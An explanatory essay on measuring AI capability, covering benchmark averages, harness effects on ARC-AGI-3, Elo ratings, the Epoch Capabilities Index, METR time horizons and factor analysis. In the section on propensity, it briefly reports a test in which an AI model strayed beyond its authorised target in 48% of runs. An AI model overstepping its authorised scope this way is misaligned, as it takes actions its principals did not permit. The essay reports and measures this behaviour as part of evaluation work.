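# Measuring AI capability along several dimensions instead of with a single score

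## What a capability is and what a test score records

AI developers, independent evaluators and government bodies usually use benchmarks to test what AI systems can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A system that solves 630 of 1,000 tasks scores 63%, and a leaderboard ranks systems by that score or by an average over several benchmarks. Some researchers and evaluators prefer to measure capability along several dimensions. They report separate values for, say, coding, work with long documents, cost and consistency, and don't combine them. Choosing between the two practices requires being clear about what a capability is and what a test score is evidence of.

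Which of two AI models is more capable can depend on the test. When Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model in autumn 2026, it reported that Argon scored 68.9% on the Vals Index, a test of knowledge work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.1%. On FrontierSWE v2, a software-engineering test, Argon scored 55.0% and Astra 65.5%. These are Google's own figures, as ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* points out, but independent results can also differ between tests. Gemini 4 Carbon, a later Google model, ranked first by a single point on an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis while leading on only four of the index's nine tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A claim that Argon is more capable than Astra therefore needs to specify the tasks and the conditions under which the two models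 attempt them.

### Capability, performance and propensity

A capability is what a system can reliably do on tasks with stated demands, under stated conditions. Performance is what the system did in one run of a test. Evaluators observe only performance and infer the capability from it.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) bases this distinction on the philosophical idea of a disposition, a stable property that consists in what would happen under certain circumstances. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough. Similarly, a model has a mathematical capability because it would probably answer correctly if given problems of a certain difficulty. Dispositions come in degrees, and they have causes, so the break depends on properties of both the glass and the blow. To measure fragility, an engineer holds the glass fixed and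 varies the force, which doesn't require knowing the chemistry of glass. In the same way, an evaluator can find the point at which a model starts to fail without knowing how it works inside.

A propensity is also a disposition, but it concerns what a system tends to do. Voudouris and colleagues identify a capability by how success varies with the demands of the task, and a propensity by how behaviour varies with incentives, such as a user's plea of urgency or a hint that nobody is watching. OpenAI built a propensity test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it strays beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. These are OpenAI's results on its own test, and even if they are accurate, they don't show whether Astra *could* attack the wrong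 target.

A capability and a test score are easy to confuse in practice, because a model that refuses a task and a model that can't do it both score zero. Some dangerous abilities may never appear in any test that an evaluator could ethically run. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing models on harmless tasks that make the same demands and extrapolating from the results, much as engineers estimate the strength of a beam without snapping it. They admit that the main scientific difficulty is finding demands that the harmless and dangerous tasks share.

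Their account gives four steps for testing a capability, which can be illustrated with simple arithmetic. The evaluator first specifies exactly which system is under test, then forms a hypothesis about what makes the problems hard, perhaps the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The evaluator next measures those features in every problem *before* any model sees it, so that "hard" doesn't just mean "whatever the models got wrong". Finally, the evaluator varies the features and records how the chance of a correct answer changes. The result is a curve, or a figure taken from it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model still nearly always succeeds.

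An ordinary benchmark average skips most of this. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with improvised indicators, namely some marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight indicators respond, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". Hotter tea would set off more of them, so the number is somewhat informative, but a different set of indicators would have given a different number.

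Few published scores meet this standard. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features make tasks hard for language models. The tea example also allows a defence of benchmarks that they don't pursue, which is that a crude indicator can rank two cups correctly by temperature without measuring the temperature of either. Whether benchmark scores can at least rank AI systems correctly depends on what they average over.

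### Capability as a function

The pieces so far fit into one expression:

P(success) = f(s, d, c)

The probability of success depends on the system *s*, the demands of the task *d* and the conditions *c*. Voudouris and colleagues write p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, θ is the relevant properties of the system and π is the relevant features of its context. Splitting π into demands and conditions is useful because demands belong to the task, while the tester usually chooses the conditions. The expression assumes that the system is trying to succeed. Modelling a propensity would require another variable for incentives.

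The system being tested can be ambiguous, since "GPT-6 Astra" could mean the trained network alone, the network with its standing instructions and safety filters, or a whole product with search and other tools. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a glass in a padded box. The glass is as fragile as before, but dropping the box tests the glass and the padding together.

Demands are a list, since a task can be long without requiring much knowledge, or short and very obscure.

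Conditions include the budget of money and time, the number of attempts, the tools (a calculator, a web browser, a place to run code) and the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory and retries. Changing only the number of attempts can greatly change a result. A model that solves a task 30% of the time on one try will solve it at least once in ten independent tries about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The extra tries help someone who can easily check the answers much more than someone who can't tell which are correct.

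A benchmark score is then an average of the function:

Score(s) = Σ w(d) · f(s, d, c₀)

Here c₀ is the one set of conditions the tester chose, and w(d) is the share of the benchmark's tasks with demands d. The score varies only with the system, because it holds the conditions fixed and averages over the demands. The people who collected the tasks usually had no particular weighting in mind.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) explain in *On the Measure of a Model* that an average score hides how a system's success varies with difficulty. Take a test with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks. System A solves all the easy ones, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. System B solves half of each kind. Both score 50%. If the mix changes to 80% hard, 10% medium and 10% easy, A falls to 15% and B stays at 50%. If it changes to 80% easy, 10% medium and 10% hard, A rises to 85%,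 though neither system has changed. Dhar and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to recover the curve of success against difficulty, and they propose a measure of generality that gives higher scores to systems whose success declines cleanly from easy to hard tasks. By that measure A is the more general system, although only B solves any hard tasks, so the measure should be reported together with the curve.

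### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Test conditions can affect a score as much as the mix of tasks does. On 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation published two headline scores for it on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most five keys, an undo and a click, and must work out both the rules and the goal by acting. The score reflects how many actions a system needs on each level compared with people, so it is not the share of games solved. Reasoning steps and tool calls inside the system don't count as actions, so a model can think at length before each move without lowering its score, though this costs more money.

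ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (OpenAI calls this compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

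| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost to nearest $100, Standard | Cost to nearest $100, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

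The two headline scores come from runs that differ in both harness and effort. The 62.7% run used the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the 99.9% run used the Provider Adapter at high effort. Scores with the Provider Adapter are 36 points higher than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, and 45 points higher at high effort. The effect of extra reasoning on Astra's scores in these games also depends on the harness, so any claim about that effect needs to name the harness. Scores across effort levels span 45 points under the Standard harness and about three under the Provider Adapter, partly because scores so close to 100% have little room to rise.

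Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than an average of several. Each cell therefore records one performance. (The same policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, which all twelve of these runs exceeded.) Chance may also partly explain why Astra did worse at low effort than with none.

OpenAI had already described a likely mechanism for a different model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model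 produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra are consistent with this result.

Both scores are correct, and they suit different purposes. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models, and argues that a future AI with fully general intelligence ought to manage under those conditions. OpenAI argues that its models train and work with their reasoning retained, so a test that doesn't retain it describes a setup few customers use. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This distinction seems sensible, and some evidence supports the worry about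 purpose-built harnesses. The Decoder reported in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Comparing scores across harnesses can mislead. A comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts Astra at 62.7% on the Standard harness, still a very large gain over Sol, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the mismatched comparison.

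Even a matched score is evidence about only one kind of task. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 roughly tied with two rivals on Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's author thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of this genre, though his test can't establish what Anthropic trained on. In discussing Astra, ARC Prize does not claim that a near-perfect score on its games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, amounts to general intelligence.

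### Kinds of scale, and the capability profile

What a reader can conclude from scores of 62.7% and 7.8% also depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only order, like finishing places in a race, where the winner may have won by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. In degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, yet a day at 20 degrees is not twice as warm as a day at 10. A ratio scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one bag of flour weighs twice as much as another.

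Costs in dollars are on a ratio scale, so we can say that Astra's 99.9% run cost 28% less than its 62.7% run. A benchmark score of 60% likewise means twice as many tasks solved as a score of 30%, but as a measure of capability it is safer to treat the percentage as ordinal. The ten points from 50% to 60% may come from routine tasks, and the ten from 80% to 90% from tasks that no earlier system had solved. The example of systems A and B above shows that a different mix of tasks can change even the order. Some composite measures are designed to provide a stronger scale, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks, and the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which expresses ability as a length of human working time.

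A capability profile lists a system's value on each dimension separately. Google's figures for autumn 2026 give a short example. GraphWalks tests how well a model handles very long texts.

| | Vals Index (knowledge work) | GraphWalks (long texts) | FrontierSWE v2 (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% | 84.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% | 71.8% | 65.5% |

Neither model is ahead in every column, so a software team and a law firm could reasonably choose different ones. A longer profile might add cost per task in dollars or how often a model gives the same answer twice, and its entries need not share a unit. Each percentage in the table is still an average that depends on which tasks and harness someone chose, and a reader needs to know both to interpret each column.

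## How single capability scores are built

The simplest way to turn a capability profile into one number is to take a weighted average of benchmark scores. Other methods rate models by comparing their work in pairs, estimate a hidden quantity from many benchmarks, or express a model's success on tasks in terms of how long those tasks take people. All of these methods rank one model above another or tie them, so anyone who uses them to rank models assumes that one quantity is enough to order them.

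### Weighted averages

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index, which averages scores from nine evaluations in four categories. Each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Evaluation | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | business projects with many source files | 15% |
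| | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across office apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | scientific work on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | research-level physics | 10% |
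| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | factual recall (10%) and not inventing answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | hard questions of reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

The total is the sum of each result multiplied by its weight. Raschka gives the category scores for the model Mistral Large 4 under version 5.0: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

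A single score also depends on the scoring rules inside each evaluation. In AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks a guardrail gets zero for the task, however many objectives it completed. GDP.pdf gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion.

A weighted average also determines how much of a gain in one ability offsets a loss in another. Terminal-Bench-Science has three times the weight of AutomationBench-AA, so a model that loses 10 points on the first and gains 30 on the second keeps the same total. The calculation includes no test of whether that trade is fair, or whether the nine evaluations measure any common ability. Artificial Analysis considers its index the most useful synthesis available but grants that it may not suit every use. For strategy and operations work, its *Capability Indexes Methodology* raises the weight of AutomationBench-AA from 5% to 35%.

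Totals from different versions of the index aren't comparable. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade the answers, and even this small update raised scores slightly, though the rankings stayed mostly the same.

### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

Some tasks, such as writing a report, have no answer key. A judge can still pick the better of two models' reports, and a pairwise rating method combines many such choices into one score per model.

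The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then A beats B with probability a / (a + b), so a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put the same idea on a logarithmic scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer program finds the ratings that best match the recorded results of head-to-head comparisons between models, usually counting a draw as half a win. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, anywhere on the scale, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Two models that have never been compared directly still get comparable ratings if they have opponents in common.

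In AA-Briefcase, AI judges compare two models' submissions for depth of analysis and for presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the pass rates on a separate checklist into artificial matches so that they count toward the same rating. It fits the ratings with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that accounts for judge quality, and sets GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort to 1000. For the index, it converts each rating to a score of (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to between 0 and 1. Within that range, 100 extra Elo points add 5 points to the AA-Briefcase score and 0.75 to the whole index, both on a 100-point scale.

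A pairwise rating assumes that if model A usually beats model B and B usually beats model C, then A usually beats C. It cannot represent three models that beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Bradley-Terry strengths have an unusually good scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that they have a true zero and that doubling a strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. But strengths measure the odds of winning, so a model with 1,000 to 1 odds of beating another at competitive programming isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming. The gap in strength also depends on how small a difference the judge can detect. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice,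 but one who can only detect differences of 50% will often hire Bob. Her lead in "hiring Elo" therefore varies with the employer, even though her productivity stays the same.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing models from different years is harder, because their scores often come from different benchmarks. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

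The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and tasks' difficulties together from the results. The central formula is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

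- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as C_m.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope. A high value means that its tasks are close together in difficulty, so scores climb quickly over a narrow range of capability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above that difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. With α = 2, a model only one unit above it scores 88%.

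Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Models tested on both an easier and a harder benchmark make it possible to compare models that share no benchmark. For example, if two benchmarks both have α = 1 and the easier one's difficulty is set to 0, an old model that scores 50% on it has a capability of 0. A middle model that scores 88% on it has a capability of 2. The middle model scores only 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3, one unit above the model's capability. A new model tested only on the harder benchmark scores 73%, so its capability is 4. The old and new models are therefore four units apart, though they have no benchmark in common.

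No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces real scores exactly, so the program finds the set that minimizes the total squared error, with a mild penalty on large values. It excludes models with three or fewer benchmark results because their estimated capability would be too uncertain.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so predicted scores stay the same if we add the same constant to every capability and difficulty. They also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve the slopes. The scale therefore has to be set by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

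The formula assumes that each model has a single capability. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they assumed it for simplicity, to see whether the result would be informative. The formula misses some differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues interpret this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

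Epoch AI notes other limitations of the index. A highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its field. Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) do this more aggressively. Developers may also publish results selectively. Epoch reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting independent results. A model's score can also shift slightly when Epoch adds data on other models, because it estimates all the scores together.

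### METR's time horizon

METR's evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and run AI models on the same tasks. For each model they then fit a curve of success against task length:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, α is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, though the AI system may finish them much faster or take longer.

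People sometimes also report an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. With natural logarithms, the formula gives the odds of success as (h/t)^α. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so with α = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 293 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of 73 minutes and a 99% horizon of 3 minutes. With a flatter curve, say α = 0.6, the 80% horizon would fall to about 29 minutes. The horizon shrinks this quickly because the curve depends on the logarithm of time, so each improvement in the odds divides the task length instead of subtracting from it.

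The two horizons can also grow at different rates. Lewis gives METR's 50% horizon as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, an increase of 145%. The 80% horizon rose by only about 40%, so the fitted curves show a much smaller gain in the length of tasks the model completes reliably. That gain matters more to someone who needs reliable results.

The time horizon relies on the assumptions that how long a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty for AI systems, and that the success rate declines along a logistic curve as tasks get longer. The second assumption can produce odd results. Lewis reports that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

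Task lengths also depend on who is timed. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers on maintenance tasks from METR's code. METR has repeatedly warned that success on its fairly tidy software tasks doesn't translate directly to other work.

### Why people want one number

Combining benchmarks into a single scale makes long trends visible. GPT and GPT-2, OpenAI's early language models, would both score zero on the research-level problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both score near the top of WinoGrande. Neither benchmark can measure all the progress from GPT-2 to o3. With the combined scale, Epoch AI can report that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023 and that no later model has led for as long.

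Forecasters need a measure with no maximum score. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models (the most capable at their release) grew by about 0.55 of their original units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended this trend to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend.

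The conversion to METR's time horizon is some evidence that the index measures more than quirks of the benchmarks it combines. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. Six of those benchmarks did better than the index, but all on small samples.

A single number is also easier to communicate and to use in other research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how outdated the AI models in academic studies were. For 12,668 papers, it compares the model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. It finds a median gap of 10.45 ECI points, which it equates to about 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The result would be hard to state as briefly if each model had a profile of several scores.

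### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Some of these uses depend only on how the models rank. GPT-4 would still have led for a year, and the papers' models would still have been behind the frontier, on any scale that keeps the same ranking. But calling one gap 1.3 times another, or extending a straight line to 2028, requires equal steps on the scale to mean equal gains in capability.

Epoch AI says that, at least in theory, equal gains on its capability index should be equally "impressive", whether a model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

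Lewis argues that the equal steps come from the formula. The logistic curve is a link function, the rule that converts differences in capability into scores. It makes the climb from 50% to 73% represent the same gain in capability as the climb from 73% to 88%. With a straight-line link, the second gain would be only about two-thirds of the first. The data don't show which link is right, since Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted almost as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.864, compared with 0.868).

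This does little harm on its own, as Lewis accepts. Replacing the index values with ranks gives nearly the same result, with a correlation of about 0.97, so a different curve would change the spacing between neighbouring models much more than the broad trend.

He puts more weight on the changing set of benchmarks. Designers aim new benchmarks at the differences between current models, so the benchmarks change along with the models. If real progress slowed while each new benchmark separated models over a narrower range of ability, scores could keep climbing at the old pace. The fit can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that all benchmarks have the same logistic curve, differing only in position and steepness. It isn't obvious why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all share one shape, and without that assumption the data determine only the order of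 the models.

The index's frontier rose by about 8 points a year until 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But some of the acceleration could come from the tests, if they shifted towards what the new models did best. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived at about the same time as these models, and he estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones.

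Epoch answers such doubts by pointing to other measures. It checked the index against three and found the same acceleration in two, a subset of maths benchmarks and METR's time horizon. The third, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it is a single benchmark with a shallower slope. Lewis replies that METR's figure may share the flaw. METR combined a set of very short software actions with a set of longer tasks, and the acceleration begins roughly where models finish the short set and start on the longer one. Longer tasks separate models more sharply because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes them 60% of the time.

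This alternative explanation is plausible, but Lewis calls it far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if AI progress really had accelerated while benchmarks happened to get steeper. He could have refit the index using only earlier or only later benchmarks, but he didn't, partly because removing some of the already sparse data might hide a real acceleration. For now, the agreement between the two graphs is weaker evidence of an acceleration in 2024 than it appears, because the same error may affect both.

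Human judgement doesn't support the spacing of the scores either. Many people found the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the method of Ho and colleagues estimated that the later jump was possibly twice as large. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases in between made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable. Lewis thinks the formula never guaranteed that its units would match how impressive a jump seems.

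*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a related essay, recommends treating mixed collections of tasks as loose orderings and investing more in benchmarks with natural scales. Minutes are one such scale, since they have a true zero and a doubled horizon is a real doubling of task length. But capability is unlikely to rise in proportion to minutes, because the 426 minutes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would then be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability show up as exponential gains in minutes. A commenter on his essay defended both measures on compatible grounds, arguing that the steady line of the ECI and the exponential curve of the time horizon express the same progress in different units.

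Another commenter claimed that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. A third objected that even temperature has no obviously correct scale, and that engineers manage by checking whether their measurements predict the outcomes they need. The ECI can be checked this way because Epoch publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. Anyone can test whether a new model scores as its index value predicts, without deciding how much capability a point represents.

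Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary, since dollars at least measure something people care about. Revenue has a true zero and equal steps, but extrapolating it can still give absurd forecasts. A commenter who also liked revenue as a measure noted that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

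## How many dimensions the test data support

A single score summarises a group of models well if the models that do well on one kind of test also do well on the others, and mostly they do. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks (17 according to its summary) rank the models they have in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as its rank on another maths test.

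Other data sets show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. In tests of people, the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). On this evidence, a single score loses less information about AI models than about people.

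### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explains this. Such an ability is called a general factor, meaning one underlying quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one way to look for it. The researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and usually rescales the columns so that they all have the same spread. A program then finds the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining differences, and so on. If all k benchmarks had the same correlation r with each other, the first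 component's share of the variance would be:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With 15 benchmarks and r = 0.73, the share is 75%. With r = 0 it is 7%.

Factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, treats each score as the sum of a part explained by a few hidden factors and a part specific to that test, including luck. Factor analysts often report percentages of the common variance, which is only the variance that tests share, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from PCA.

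Both methods need a rule for how many components or factors to keep. In parallel analysis, the researcher generates random tables the same size as the real one and keeps only the components larger than those found in the random tables.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. Its main weights are all positive and lie between 0.19 and 0.30, so it resembles a plain average. The second component is much smaller, and parallel analysis puts it on the borderline of what chance could produce. These are its largest weights:

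| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level maths | −0.26 |

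A model ranks high on this component if it is good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced maths for its general level. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". The pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. But many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps using the five most similar models, which may make the table look more regular than a complete one would.

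Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs success on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so the size of the first component doesn't distinguish between them. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is somewhat stronger evidence, though that training might also carry over to other tasks.

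Krakauer describes the same dispute in psychology. A general factor can usefully summarize human test scores even if no single capacity in the brain causes the scores to correlate.

### Why studies count different numbers of factors

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in 2024. The models they studied are now out of date, but newer counts differ even more. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reviews several of these counts and adds another from 12 benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyses 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

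| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues, 2026 | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for keeping factors. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule, which keeps any component that accounts for more variance than one average benchmark, together with a threshold for total variance. Parallel analysis keeps only components larger than chance would produce. It is usually stricter, but it becomes more lenient as the number of models grows, because chance then produces smaller components. With 96 models, Zhu's second component needed to account for as much variance as 1.57 benchmarks, but it accounted for 0.91. Kearns had 4,395 models, so factors that were much weaker could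 pass.

A factor that fails such a test can still be real. Zhu checked this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tool use, the plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. The gain is small, but its confidence interval excluded zero. The other eight benchmarks also showed a gain, so the result doesn't show that economic work is a separate ability. Three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Zhu's finding of a single factor therefore means that any further dimensions were too weak to detect with 96 models, though they may still improve predictions a little.

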